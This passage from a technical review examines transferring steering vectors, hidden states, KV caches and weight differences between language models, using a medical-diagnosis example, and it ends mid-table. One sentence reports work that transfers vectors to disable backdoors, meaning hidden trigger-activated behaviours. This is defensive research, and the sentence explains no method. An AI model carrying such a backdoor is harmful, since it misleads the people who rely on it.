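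The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The honesty vector came from a 7B chat model's hidden states for the same questions under two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other to pretend to be a dishonest one. The recipients were base models, which had no chat training. The vector raised Llama 2 13B's accuracy from 17.9% to 36.5%, almost matching the 36.8% of that model's chat version. The average gain was 15.3 percentage points across three recipients of about 13B and 13.3 points across three of 65B to 70B. Telling these base models in the prompt to be truthful hardly helped.

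A fairness vector converted from another model reduced Llama 2 13B's share of toxic replies from 91.8% to 34.1% and only slightly increased its prediction error on ordinary text. A vector from the 13B chat model, which needed no conversion, reduced the share to 22.5%, so some of the effect was lost between the models. Neither test shows that the vectors changed only the intended concept. An honesty vector might also change how formally or cautiously a model writes, which would barely affect its average prediction error on web text.

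Two papers from 2025 extended this work. In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues found that a linear map also worked for concepts other than those used to fit it, and that vectors from small models could control larger ones. Working on new concepts makes the transfer useful, because fitting a map on a concept requires already having the recipient's vector for it. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer et al. moved vectors across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to make models refuse harmful requests and to disable backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in the prompt.

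### Moved vectors against the recipient's own

It is better to compare a moved vector with the recipient model's own vector than with no steering, because any shortfall then comes from the move. A comparison with no steering shows only that something useful was transferred. Puri, Berend and colleagues made the better comparison in *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) for ten topics, including gardening, video games, and health and well-being. They used an SAE with about 16,000 labelled entries for Gemma 2 2B as a dictionary of concepts, and fitted maps from it to other models on 500,000 text samples. The table gives results for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0 means that steering never made the topic more common in the model's text, and 100 means that every text expressed it.

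| Layer | Llama's own vector | Moved by Procrustes | Moved by least squares | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 6.6 | 2.6 |

On average, the vectors moved with Procrustes scored 5.6 points below Llama's own vectors, which is a small loss for a move between model families. The score takes the best of ten steering strengths and counts only whether the topic appears, so a vector that also damaged the text could still score well.

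The poor results for least squares are probably weak evidence about the method in general. Puri and colleagues fitted it without a penalty on large entries. They also scaled every row of each map to unit length, which distorts a least-squares map but doesn't change a Procrustes map, whose rows already have unit length.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* compares how well probes and steering vectors transfer between models. It fits ridge maps between Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on 12,800 Wikipedia passages that were not chosen for the concepts. It then transfers probes and difference-of-means steering vectors for truthfulness and sentiment from each model to the other two, using one rule for probes and another for steering vectors. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the recipient's own probes. The transferred steering vectors had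 44 to 93% of the effect of the recipient's own, a smaller share than the probes kept in 11 of 12 cases.

Part of this gap comes from the AUROC scale. The recipients' own probes scored near its maximum of 1, where even a clear loss of separation lowers the score only slightly. On a measure without this ceiling, the probes kept 65 to 79% and beat the steering vectors in 9 of 12 cases. Nine of the cases were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance.

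Errors in the maps may explain some of the steering loss. The maps accounted for 48 to 70% of the variance in the recipient's hidden states on new Wikipedia passages, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on general text could fit clinical notes just as poorly, so a medical transplant would need medical texts in the fitting data.

### Why a rotation may be nearly enough

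Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved a different kind of vector, one for each word in the vocabulary. For a word $t$ with output vector $u_t$, they compute

$$v_t = J^\top u_t$$

where $J$ contains the average effect of a small change at the chosen layer on the final hidden states of the same and later tokens. The dot product of $v_t$ with any small edit predicts how much that edit will raise the word's score. By this definition $v_t$ is a kind of read direction, but Murphy and Brostow also steer with it. The two uses call for different conversion rules unless the map is a rotation.

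In one experiment, a rotation was fitted on 6,000 words for each of 56 pairs of models, then used to move the vectors of 300 other words. The pairs were drawn from 17 models, and the two models in each pair came from different families. Each moved vector was scored by the rank correlation between its effect on the probabilities of 2,499 other words and the effect of the recipient model's own vector. The correlation averaged 0.78 at middle layers and 0.72 at late ones. Ridge regression reached 0.85 and 0.78, so a rotation achieved about 92% of the best linear map's correlation. Rescaling individual axes accounted for most of the remaining difference.

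Much of this agreement already exists in the models' vocabularies. A linear map based only on the output vectors, ignoring what the layers compute, scored 0.68 at both depths. But at 20 to 33% of the depth, such a map scored only 0.44 to 0.48, while the full method with a linear map scored about 0.85. The models' layers therefore also turn an early change into words in similar ways.

Murphy and Brostow attribute part of the explanation to normalisation. Most language models rescale the hidden state to a standard length before passing it to a layer. Rotating the whole space doesn't change lengths, so the rest of the model can compensate exactly. Stretching one axis, as the matrix $M$ in the example does, changes lengths by different amounts for different texts, and the next layer can't undo that with a fixed matrix. The angles inside a single model are therefore not arbitrary at these layers.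 (The freedom to stretch in Lee and Kondor's theorem applies after the last normalisation.) Normalisation doesn't explain why two separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that both models learn the same relations between concepts because they learn from the same world, but they don't test this.

The agreement extends partly to models that were never trained on text. Murphy and Brostow moved word vectors between language models and image classifiers trained only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered classes. The moved vectors had 20 to 23% of the effect of the recipient model's own vectors. In the image classifiers, about two thirds of the increase for a class also occurred in closely related classes, so a moved vector often favored the right group of animals or objects without singling out the right class.

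### A pointer or new content?

A moved vector could do two things. It could act as a pointer, pushing the recipient towards something it already represents, or it could bring in content that the recipient lacked. For a least-squares map, a short calculation favours the first. Let $\Sigma_A$ be the covariance matrix of the donor's hidden states. Without a penalty, the fitted map is $M = \mathrm{Cov}(h_B, h_A)\,\Sigma_A^{-1}$. Now take the donor's concept vector $v$ and the probe that corresponds to it, $w = \Sigma_A^{-1} v$. The moved vector is

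$$M v = \mathrm{Cov}(h_B, h_A)\,w = \mathrm{Cov}(h_B,\; w \cdot h_A)$$

The moved vector is the covariance between the recipient's hidden states and the donor's reading of the concept. It describes how the recipient's states change across the fitting texts as the donor's reading increases. If they don't change with the reading, the vector is zero. If the recipient's states encode only that a text is about poison, while the donor's distinguish organophosphates from other poisons, the vector will mostly represent poison in general.

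Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by experiment, suggesting that a transplant only shifts the recipient along a direction it already has. They moved emotion vectors between five Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The two smallest gained nothing from other models' vectors, and plots of their hidden states showed no clear distinction between emotions. They also tested Amber 7B, whose developers released versions from throughout its training, and found that the final version's emotion vectors worked better on later versions than on early ones. However, a very small or barely trained model may be unable to name emotions whatever its hidden states contain, which could also explain these results.

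A comparison of two donors also suggests that the vectors did not carry the donor's ability, because the better donor helped less. LLaMA 7B scored 17.6% on TruthfulQA on its own. A vector from the chat version of Llama 2 7B, a close relative that scored 31.2%, raised this to 25.1%. A vector from Mistral 7B, which scored 35.1%, raised it only to 21.4%.

An honesty vector from the 7B chat model raised Llama 2 13B to 36.5%, while one from the 7B base model raised it only to 25.1%. Chat training evidently added something useful to the vector, which seems to suggest that a vector can give the recipient new content. But the recipient had no chat training, and its own weights turned the vector into better answers, so it must already have been able to favour true statements over false ones. Dong and colleagues think chat training makes a model express concepts it learned earlier. A chat model may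 simply respond more strongly to an instruction to be honest, which would give a cleaner vector.

A vector that only points a model to information it already has can still be useful. The chapter vector helped II-Medical-8B, which had the relevant information but failed to use it. A medical vector is unlikely to help a recipient that has never learned the relevant fact, such as that atropine counteracts organophosphates. Dong and colleagues also doubt that their method can improve skills such as coding or reasoning.

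A researcher could test this directly by teaching the donor about an invented drug, moving the drug's vector to a recipient that has never encountered the drug, and asking the recipient what the drug treats. If the recipient answered correctly more often than chance, that would show that content had moved. With a map fitted on ordinary texts, the transfer should fail, according to the calculation above, unless the recipient already represents the disease and the vector happens to point to it.

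## Can a state of reasoning be moved between models?

A concept vector moved into another model seems mostly to steer the recipient towards something it already represents. A hidden state taken from the middle of a problem could also carry conclusions the donor has already reached. Suppose a donor model has read the tractor case and concluded that the patient has organophosphate poisoning. If an experimenter could put the donor's hidden state into a smaller model that hadn't reached that conclusion, the smaller model would only have to choose the antidote.

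Such a state belongs to a single input, which makes it harder to move. A concept vector is an average over many texts, so errors in individual states mostly cancel, and the recipient keeps its own state and receives only an addition. When a converted state replaces the recipient's own, nothing averages out. With the alignment map $M$ and constant $k$ from before, the recipient gets

$$M h_A + k = h_B + e$$

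where $h_B$ is the state it would have computed itself and $e$ is the map's error. If the map explains 88% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.88$), $e$ is typically about a third as long as the difference between a state and the average state. Those differences are what distinguish one patient from another.

A model's reasoning about a case is rarely held in one hidden state. As the model works through the case, it stores information at every token and layer, and it uses attention to draw on that information when processing later tokens. Copying one token's state at one layer leaves out the rest. The recipient model's later layers must also be able to use the copied state, although they were trained only on states from its own earlier layers.

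### A test on multi-hop questions

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) tried to transfer a state of reasoning from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M, two small models that share a design and split text into the same tokens. Each of the 396 test items gave a context and a question that required several steps of inference, and both models read the whole prompt. The researchers took hidden states from about two thirds of the way through the 160M model, converted them with a linear map, and inserted them about two thirds of the way through the 410M model.

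The map was good by geometric measures. It explained 88% of the variance in the recipient's states after they were scaled to unit length, and the converted states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the recipient's own. The table shows how often the recipient's reply contained the right answer.

| What the recipient received | Right answer in the reply |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% |
| The donor's written notes instead of the context | 8.3% |
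| Converted states, added at a strength of 0.01 | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% converted states | 4.9% |
| Converted states in place of its own | 0.3% |
| The same, rescaled to the usual length | 0.8% |
| Converted states from other questions | 0.5–0.6% |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0.0% |
| Zeros | 0.3% |
| Its own states, copied back in | 8.8% |

Adding converted states produced a small gain that could be due to chance. Replacing the recipient's states with converted ones ruined its answers. The copying procedure did not cause this, because copying the recipient's own states back in changed nothing.

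The converted states had an average length of 0.85, compared with 68.7 for the recipient's own, but when Zhang and Xin corrected this, performance recovered by only half a percentage point. They attribute most of the loss to remaining errors in direction, or to the converted states being unlike those the later layers normally process. They recommend training future maps on how well the recipient performs with the converted states, instead of on how closely those states match its own.

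A cosine of 0.97 still leaves a sizeable error. The angle is 13 degrees, which makes the error about 23% as long as the state. Differences of roughly this size can decide whether an answer is right. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compared states that led a model to the right answer to a question with states that led it to a wrong one. The averages of the two groups were only 27 degrees apart in Llama 3.1 8B and 21 degrees in Qwen 2.5 7B.

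The Pythia experiment could hardly have shown an improvement, though. The map was trained to reproduce the recipient's own states, which score 8.8%, so a perfect map would have scored 8.8% too. To score higher, the converted states would have had to differ from the recipient's in exactly the ways that better reasoning requires, but training penalised every difference. There was also probably little reasoning to transfer, since the donor was the smaller model and its written notes didn't help either. The result for added states is also weak evidence, because the added vector was at most about 1% as long as the state it changed.

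The experiment therefore shows convincingly that a converted state can match well and still be unusable, but it gives much less evidence about whether a useful intermediate result could be moved from one model to another.

### What a good fit can miss

An error $e$ in the hidden state changes the next tokens' scores by roughly $Je$, where $J$ is the matrix in Shafran and Geva's formula. $R^2$ does not include $J$, so it weights each error only by its length.

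Suppose a state consists of two numbers, with variances of 99 and 1, and the later layers use only the second. A map that reproduces only the first number has an $R^2$ of 0.99 but transfers nothing the recipient can use, while a map with an $R^2$ of 0.01 can transfer everything the later layers need by reproducing only the second. Real models may be close to this case, since Shafran and Geva found that the output was sensitive to only about 1% of the hidden state's dimensions.

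Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, used a small neural network to convert states from Qwen2 0.5B to Phi-3-mini, and from each of these to Mistral 7B. For 45 to 50% of new questions, the converted state was closer to the recipient model's own state for that question than to its state for any of 19 other questions. Random guessing would achieve 5%.

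The converted state then replaced the state of the last token in a prompt that contained only "Answer:", so the recipient generated text without the question in its prompt. In Phi-3-mini, 7 of 30 texts (23.3%) matched the donor's question better than any other. None did when the state came from a different question. In Mistral the rate was zero with both donors, although its states had been just as easy to match. The Phi-3-mini result comes from only ten questions and may reflect their topics more than any reasoning about them.

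In a preliminary trial in the same study, replacing the first token's state ruined everything the model wrote afterwards. In these models, that state is unusually large and hardly depends on the text. Zhang and Xin replaced the states of the whole prompt, including the first token, which may account for part of the damage they saw.

### Moving everything the donor has read

A transplant can also move far more than one layer's states. At each layer, every attention head computes a key vector and a value vector for each token. The key determines how much attention the token receives from later tokens, and the value is the information it passes to them. Models store these vectors in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid reprocessing the prompt for each new token.

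In *Cross-Model KV Cache Transfer in LLM Families*, Heo, Shafipour and colleagues (2026) converted whole caches so that a larger model could answer a prompt that only a smaller model from the same family had processed. One layer of Qwen3 14B explained 56% of the variance in the keys of Qwen3 32B, and several layers together explained 79%. Some of the information stored at one layer of the larger model is therefore spread across several layers of the smaller one.

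The table shows how much of its normal accuracy the recipient kept. The average covers five benchmarks and corrects for guessing. In HellaSwag, the model chooses the most plausible ending of a passage. GSM8K consists of school maths problems that the model solves step by step in writing.

| Donor and recipient | Average | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B to 32B | 96% | 98% | 96% |
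| Qwen3 8B to 32B | 81% | 95% | 69% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 8B | 66% | 93% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 63% | 94% | 18% |
| Ministral 3 3B to 14B | 15% | 68% | 3% |
| Ministral 3 8B to 14B | 11% | 59% | 2% |

Step-by-step reasoning suffered most in every pair except the first, probably because the model reads the converted cache again at each step and one wrong number makes the answer wrong. A transplant that seems nearly perfect on multiple-choice questions may still fail at the task a developer cares about.

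$R^2$ again failed to predict success. Its correlation with the accuracy kept on HellaSwag was −0.20 across 12 transfers. The similarity of the attention heads' outputs was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.57, although 12 cases are too few to be sure of either number. Replacing the linear map with a nonlinear one raised the share of accuracy kept on HellaSwag by up to 37 points in the difficult Ministral pairs. Heo and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear map moving the errors into directions that have little effect on attention.

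### Correcting one model with another's states

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee report the most optimistic results in *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026). They paired five donor models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with four recipients of 1 to 4 billion. For each of the 20 pairs, they selected the questions that only the donor answered correctly. They then scaled the donor's converted state to suit the recipient and blended it into the recipient's state at the last token, with $\alpha$ as the converted state's share of the blend.

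The maps explained about 50% of the variance on TruthfulQA and 40% on GSM8K. Blending corrected between 14.0% and 50.0% of the selected TruthfulQA questions, depending on the pair, with a mean of 25.2%. On GSM8K the mean was 25.5%.

Across the pairs, the correlation between $R^2$ and the share of corrected answers was −0.07. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that pointing in the right direction matters more than explaining variance. But the best $R^2$ for each pair fell between 0.62 and 0.68, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. With 20 pairs, the observed value is also compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.4.

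There is also no reason to expect a strong positive correlation. As in the Pythia experiment, the map's target was the recipient's own state, here on questions that the recipient mostly got wrong. A perfect map would return the state that produced the wrong answer, so blending it in would not correct that answer.

It is unclear how many of the corrections came from the donor's reasoning. Every selected answer was already wrong, so a disturbance could correct answers but could not make a right one wrong. Each reported rate is also the best of 128 combinations of layers and strengths. The researchers tested the map's fit against shuffled data, but they don't report trying a random vector or the converted state from another question. Either test would show how many answers a disturbance of the same size corrects without the donor's reasoning about that question.

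The GSM8K results give further reason for doubt. The weakest blend tested, $\alpha = 0.25$, was best in 99.4% of cases, and blends of 0.8 or more corrected nothing. Armstrong and colleagues take this as a sign that mathematical representations are fragile. However, their edit appears to have stayed active while the model wrote its answer. If so, a strong blend would have put nearly the same vector into every new token, which would prevent any multi-step calculation.

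### Why a map can collapse in another domain

Armstrong and colleagues then fitted each map on 200 questions from one benchmark and tested it on 100 from the other.

| Fitted on | Tested on | Mean $R^2$ over 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | 0.34 |
| TruthfulQA | GSM8K | −3.83 |
| GSM8K | GSM8K | 0.26 |
| GSM8K | TruthfulQA | −1.73 |

All 20 pairs had a negative $R^2$ in both directions, which means that the map did worse than always guessing the average state of the test questions. Armstrong and colleagues infer that verbal and mathematical reasoning occupy perpendicular subspaces. If they were right, a transplant of medical reasoning would need its own map, but medical reasoning would also be easier to separate from other kinds.

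A map fitted on too narrow a set of data would fail in the same way. Suppose that a donor's state has two coordinates, $t_1$ and $t_2$, and the recipient's state is always $t_1 + t_2$. In verbal questions $t_1$ varies and $t_2$ is 0. In maths questions $t_1$ varies with a variance of 1, and $t_2$ is always 2. A regression on the verbal questions finds the coefficient of $t_1$ but has no data about $t_2$, so it predicts $t_1$ alone. On every maths question it is wrong by 2, which gives

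$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{2^2}{1} = -3$$

Yet one linear map fits both domains perfectly, and in both domains the questions differ along the same direction, $t_1$.

More generally, suppose a map returns roughly the average state of its own domain, $\mu_{\text{old}}$, for every question from the new one. Then

$$R^2 \approx -\frac{\|\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\sigma^2_{\text{new}}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{new}}$ is the recipient's average state in the new domain and $\sigma^2_{\text{new}}$ is the variance of its states around it. Everything in this formula concerns the recipient, so the donor should hardly matter. The published figures fit this prediction. For maps fitted on TruthfulQA and tested on GSM8K, $R^2$ was between −7.9 and −8.2 for all five donors when Qwen 2.5 1.5B was the recipient, and between −1.8 and −1.9 for all five when it was Phi-3-mini.

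The fitting data were narrow, because two hundred states span at most 199 dimensions around their average, while the donors' states have thousands. Heo and colleagues fitted their maps on about 128,000 tokens of general web text, and the same maps worked for both common-sense questions and maths in Qwen3 14B and 32B. One linear map can therefore serve both domains, at least between closely related models.

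The collapse is better explained by applying a regression outside the data it was fitted on than by a difference in geometry between the domains. Fitting one map on both benchmarks would help settle the question. If it did about as well on each benchmark as the map fitted on that benchmark alone, the domains would share a common alignment.

### A memory that survives the change of model

In *LatentPort* (2026), Villani moved the entire inference state of Qwen3.5 4B into Qwen3.5 9B. Both are hybrid models in which eight of the 32 layers keep a KV cache and the other 24 compress the text read so far into fixed-size matrices, updated with every token. The smaller model read 4,096 tokens of a document. The larger model then received the resulting state and predicted the next 64 tokens without reading the earlier text.

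The table shows the average prediction loss on 64 web documents, where lower is better.

| Model that makes the predictions | Loss |
|---|---|
| 9B, after reading the document itself | 1.913 |
| 9B, with the 4B model's memory and a trained correction | 1.989 |
| 9B, with the 4B model's memory and no correction | 2.018 |
| 4B, continuing from its own memory | 2.042 |
| 9B, with no earlier text | 2.842 |
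| 9B, with the corrected memory of another document | 3.178 |

With the corrected memory, the larger model predicted the text better than the model that had read it. The larger model did worse with memory from the wrong document than with no memory, so it must have been using details of the document and not just a generally useful state.

In an earlier experiment on 64 books, the converted KV cache alone reduced the loss from 3.25 to 3.12. Adding the converted matrices and their short buffers reduced it to 2.37, compared with 2.16 when the 9B model read the text itself. Someone who tested only the cache might have concluded that the memory could not be transferred.

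The matrices worked best when Villani copied them unchanged. A learned map brought them closer to the 9B model's own matrices, reducing the normalised error from 0.67 to 0.50, but made the predictions worse. The two comparisons used different texts, so they don't cleanly test how fit relates to behaviour, though the result agrees with those on KV caches. The trained correction worked better because its training compared the recipient's predictions with those it would have made after reading the text, as Zhang and Xin had recommended for future maps.

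The conditions were unusually favourable. The two models belong to the same family and their memories have the same shape, and Villani suggests that similar training may have given them compatible coordinates. After each prediction, the recipient also received the document's real next token, which keeps small errors from accumulating. The handoff still missed the study's own thresholds for near-native performance. The experiment also tested text prediction rather than problem solving, so it shows only that a record of the text the donor processed can be moved to a recipient that already has the ability to use it.

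### Moving one intermediate result

The clearest example of a moved conclusion comes from Show-o2, a model that generates both text and images. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026), in *The Elephant in the Question*, fed the hidden state of a single word into the model's own image generator to see what image it produced. They then trained a copy of the model, without using the text answers, until those images were right. For example, after a story about putting white bread in a toaster, the hidden state of the word "bread" should produce an image of brown toast.

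Replacing the subject word's state in the original model with the trained copy's state at every layer raised the number of correct answers on 56 other stories from 41 to between 47 and 49, depending on the training run. The replacement reproduced 21 to 39% of the copy's gain in how strongly it preferred the right answer.

Moving one word's states can therefore give a model a useful intermediate result that it had not computed. But the recipient had the same architecture and nearly the same weights as the donor, so the experiment needed no alignment map. Most of the gain also did not transfer, probably because training had changed the states of other words too. Braun and colleagues add that they moved whole states, so they can't tell which information in them caused the improvement.

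The chain-of-thought study moved intermediate results within one model. It had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B solve questions from 25 tasks step by step, then copied the state of each word they wrote, one at a time, into the last token of a prompt that asked for only the answer. On average, 17% of the states from Llama and 28% of those from Qwen led to the right answer.

For each question, the study averaged these successful states to get $c^+$ and the unsuccessful ones to get $c^-$, then computed the direction $c^+ - 0.5\,c^-$. It then rotated the last token's state to point in that direction, without changing its length.

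| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 46% | 52% |
| Written reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Immediate answer, with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Immediate answer, with one average direction per task | 46% | 50% |

The models wrote about 19 tokens per question with their own directions, roughly a tenth as many as with full written reasoning.

These scores exaggerate what the states contain, because building a direction requires knowing the right answer. For a yes-or-no question, one could try a couple of hundred states, keep those that happened to produce the right answer, and score almost perfectly without any reasoning. The maths results are harder to explain this way because the models often wrote out a short calculation, so the inserted direction didn't simply supply the final number.

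The average direction for a task gave no improvement, even on the questions used to build it. Averaging would probably have preserved a general "reason carefully" component, so the helpful part seems to have been specific to each question. That means it can't be prepared in advance for a new patient.

### What best explains each failure

Entanglement between concepts makes it hard to move one concept without moving others, but these experiments moved whole states or whole caches, so entanglement does not explain any of the failed transfers between models well. It would matter if a developer wanted to move the donor model's diagnosis without also moving, say, its error about the patient's age.

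Poor alignment best explains the damage in the Pythia experiment, because the recipient worked normally with its own states and failed with the converted ones. It also best explains the weak Ministral transfers, since a better map improved them without any change to the recipient, and part of the remaining gap in LatentPort, since the small correction removed about 27% of that gap. The collapse between TruthfulQA and GSM8K is also an alignment failure, caused by fitting on one kind of question. The failure in Mistral 7B is harder to diagnose because, although Mistral was a capable recipient, either the conversion or the choice of a single token could have been at fault.

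A missing ability better explains why the Pythia transplant didn't help than why it did harm. The recipient answered fewer than 9% of the questions correctly even with the full text and its own states, and the donor may have had no better result to transfer.

Giving the recipient the donor's conclusion in words would help to tell these explanations apart. In the tractor case, an experimenter could tell the recipient that the patient has organophosphate poisoning. If the recipient then chose atropine, but didn't when given the donor's hidden state, the problem would be the transfer. If it failed to choose atropine in both cases, it would probably lack the medical knowledge needed for the next step.

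The average task direction failed for a different reason. Donor and recipient were the same model, so no alignment was needed, but averaging the results of different questions doesn't produce a method for solving new ones. In all the transfers that clearly worked, the donor had already processed the same document, story or question that the recipient was given. A hospital could perhaps use such a transfer to pass a case from one model to another, but the donor would have to process every new case first.

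## Can the skill be moved through the weights, or kept separate by training?

A recipient model needs the right weights to handle new cases without the donor. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed across prompts. They determine which hidden states a model produces and how it uses them, so a developer might be able to transfer medical reasoning through the weights even if no part of a hidden state contains it.

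### What a change in weights can do that a vector can't

Suppose one layer reads two numbers, the signs of poisoning and the signs of asthma. It writes two others, which favour atropine and salbutamol (a common asthma drug). Medical training changes the layer's weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

so its output for an input $x$ changes by $\Delta W x$. For a poisoned patient, $x = (1, 0)$, the change is $(1, 0)$, which favours atropine. For a patient with asthma it is $(0, 1)$, which favours salbutamol. A vector averaged over the two patients is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and adding it favours both drugs equally, whoever the patient is. In general, the average of $\Delta W x$ over many inputs is $\Delta W \bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the average input. Averaging keeps what training does for an average patient and loses the rule that links treatments to symptoms.

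Because of entanglement, a change in weights can still affect more than the intended concept. The simplest change has the form $\Delta W = p\,q^\top$, which adds $(q \cdot x)\,p$ to the output. It reads with $q$ and writes along $p$, as the successful transplant in two dimensions did with $m^*$ and $m$. Moving a skill through the weights therefore moves the reading and the writing together. But if $q$ also responds to engine faults, medical training will change the model's answers about engines.

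### Adding a task vector

A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning, $\theta_{\text{tuned}}$, and its weights before, $\theta_0$. Adding it to another model is a single sum:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{tuned}} - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\tau$$

The two models must have the same architecture and should descend from the same pretrained model. Otherwise, the weight in a given position may have a different function in each model.

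Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, used a variant of this subtraction to isolate reasoning. They took two versions of Qwen 2.5 trained on the GSM8K maths problems. One had learned by imitating worked solutions, and the other had also undergone reinforcement learning, which rewards good attempts. Subtracting the first model's weights from the second's should cancel the knowledge they share. They added the difference to the standard chat version of Qwen 2.5, in two sizes.

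| Benchmark | 1.5B | With the vector | With the vector and a prompt | 7B | With the vector | With the vector and a prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 45.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 55.3% | 58.9% | 60.3% |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9% | 57.1% | 59.2% | 76.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 39.6% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| BigBenchHard (mostly logic) | 6.7% | 16.9% | 19.0% | 27.3% | 28.2% | 28.7% |

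Zbeeb and colleagues emphasise the gains from using the vector with the prompt "Think step by step", but they didn't test the prompt alone, so the gains from the vector alone are the fairer measure. Most of these are 1 to 4 points, from single runs, and each GSM8K score has a standard error of about 1.4 points. The jump on BigBenchHard is larger, but a score of 6.7% is so low that the small model may often have failed to answer in the expected form. The researchers noticed that the vector made the model format its output more consistently, which could account for some of the improvement.

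Subtracting the vector gives stronger evidence. With the same prompt, the 1.5B model scored 50.0% on GSM8K when the researchers added the vector and 33.4% when they subtracted it. A random change to the weights would on average do as much damage when added as when subtracted, so the gap of nearly 17 points indicates that the vector's direction matters for arithmetic.

It is less clear how general the skill is. The donor models were trained on GSM8K's own training problems, so part of their GSM8K gain may be specific to such problems. In separate tests, a vector from code training raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points, and the maths vector raised the code score by 1.8 points. These gains are the closest any of the experiments has come to moving general problem solving, but they are small and none of the benchmarks was medical. A medical version could train two copies of a model on the same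 clinical cases, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, then check whether the difference between their weights helps more with new patient cases than with engine problems.

### Merging medical models with chat models

Model merging combines the weights of two or more whole models. Lyu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Countering Catastrophic Forgetting of Large Language Models for Better Instruction Following*, merged GatorTronLlama, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained further on medical literature and hospital notes, with Meta's chat version of the same model. Medical training often makes a model worse at following instructions, and they hoped to restore that ability. In the simplest merge, each weight is an average of the two models' weights. Since both started from the same weights $\theta_0$, this amounts to adding two scaled-down task vectors:

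$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{medical}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{chat}} = \theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_{\text{medical}} + \alpha\,\tau_{\text{chat}}$$

Spherical interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc instead of a straight line, which better preserves the overall size of the weights. The table shows one of the SLERP merges.

| Model | Medical questions | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTronLlama | 69.0% | 22.4% |
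| Chat version of Llama 3.1 8B | 68.5% | 52.5% |
| Merge, 70% of the way to the chat version | 69.7% | 51.7% |

Merging gave the medical model the chat model's ability to follow instructions without lowering its scores on these tests. But the medical model was only half a point better than the chat model to begin with, so this is a weak test of whether merging preserves medical ability. A merge 40% of the way to the chat model scored highest on the medical questions, at 70.4%. The researchers then fine-tuned that merge on five clinical writing tasks, and it scored higher than either original model on all of them. Those scores measure similarity to reference texts, so a summary could score well and still be medically wrong.

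In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on German medical web pages, then merged each with its original. The medical training cut Qwen3 4B's score on a German version of the math benchmark GSM8K from 71.2% to 57.9%, and merging brought it back to 72.2%. The 8B model fell from 78.8% to 72.0% and recovered to 76.2%. On average over five general benchmarks, every merged model did at least as well as its original.

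The medical gains were less consistent. Only two of the eight merged models scored higher than their originals on HealthBench, which scores health conversations using doctor-written criteria. The test used 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, so small differences mean little.

Doll and colleagues also measured how much training the adapted models needed to reach 90% of their final gain on two measures. The median was 1.7 billion tokens for another language model's preference for their answers, and 3.5 billion for accuracy on medical exam questions. The difference falls just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$), but in ratings of individual qualities, helpfulness, clarity and engagement also levelled off early, while factual accuracy kept improving. A model's answers can apparently sound more medical before they become more accurate, so a transplant judged by how its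 answers read could seem to have moved knowledge when it had mostly moved style.

*Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) applies this kind of merging to larger models, using medical versions of Mistral and Qwen with 7 to 24 billion parameters, again to restore instruction following.

### Merging medical models with reasoning models

A merge between a medical model and a reasoning model comes closer to the developer's aim. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RCP-Merging*, combined two descendants of Qwen 2.5 7B: Meditron3, trained on medicine, and a DeepSeek-R1 model, trained to write long chains of reasoning. Their method keeps the reasoning model's whole task vector and adds a selection of the entries in the medical one:

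$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tau_{\text{reasoning}} + \lambda\,(M \odot \tau_{\text{medical}})$$

Here $M$ has a 1 for each weight whose medical change is kept and a 0 for every other weight, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The method chooses $M$ by estimating how much each weight matters for medical texts and for reasoning texts.

| Model | MedQA (medical exams) | PubMedQA (medical research) | GSM8K (school maths) | AIME 2024 (competition maths) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
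|---|---|---|---|---|---|
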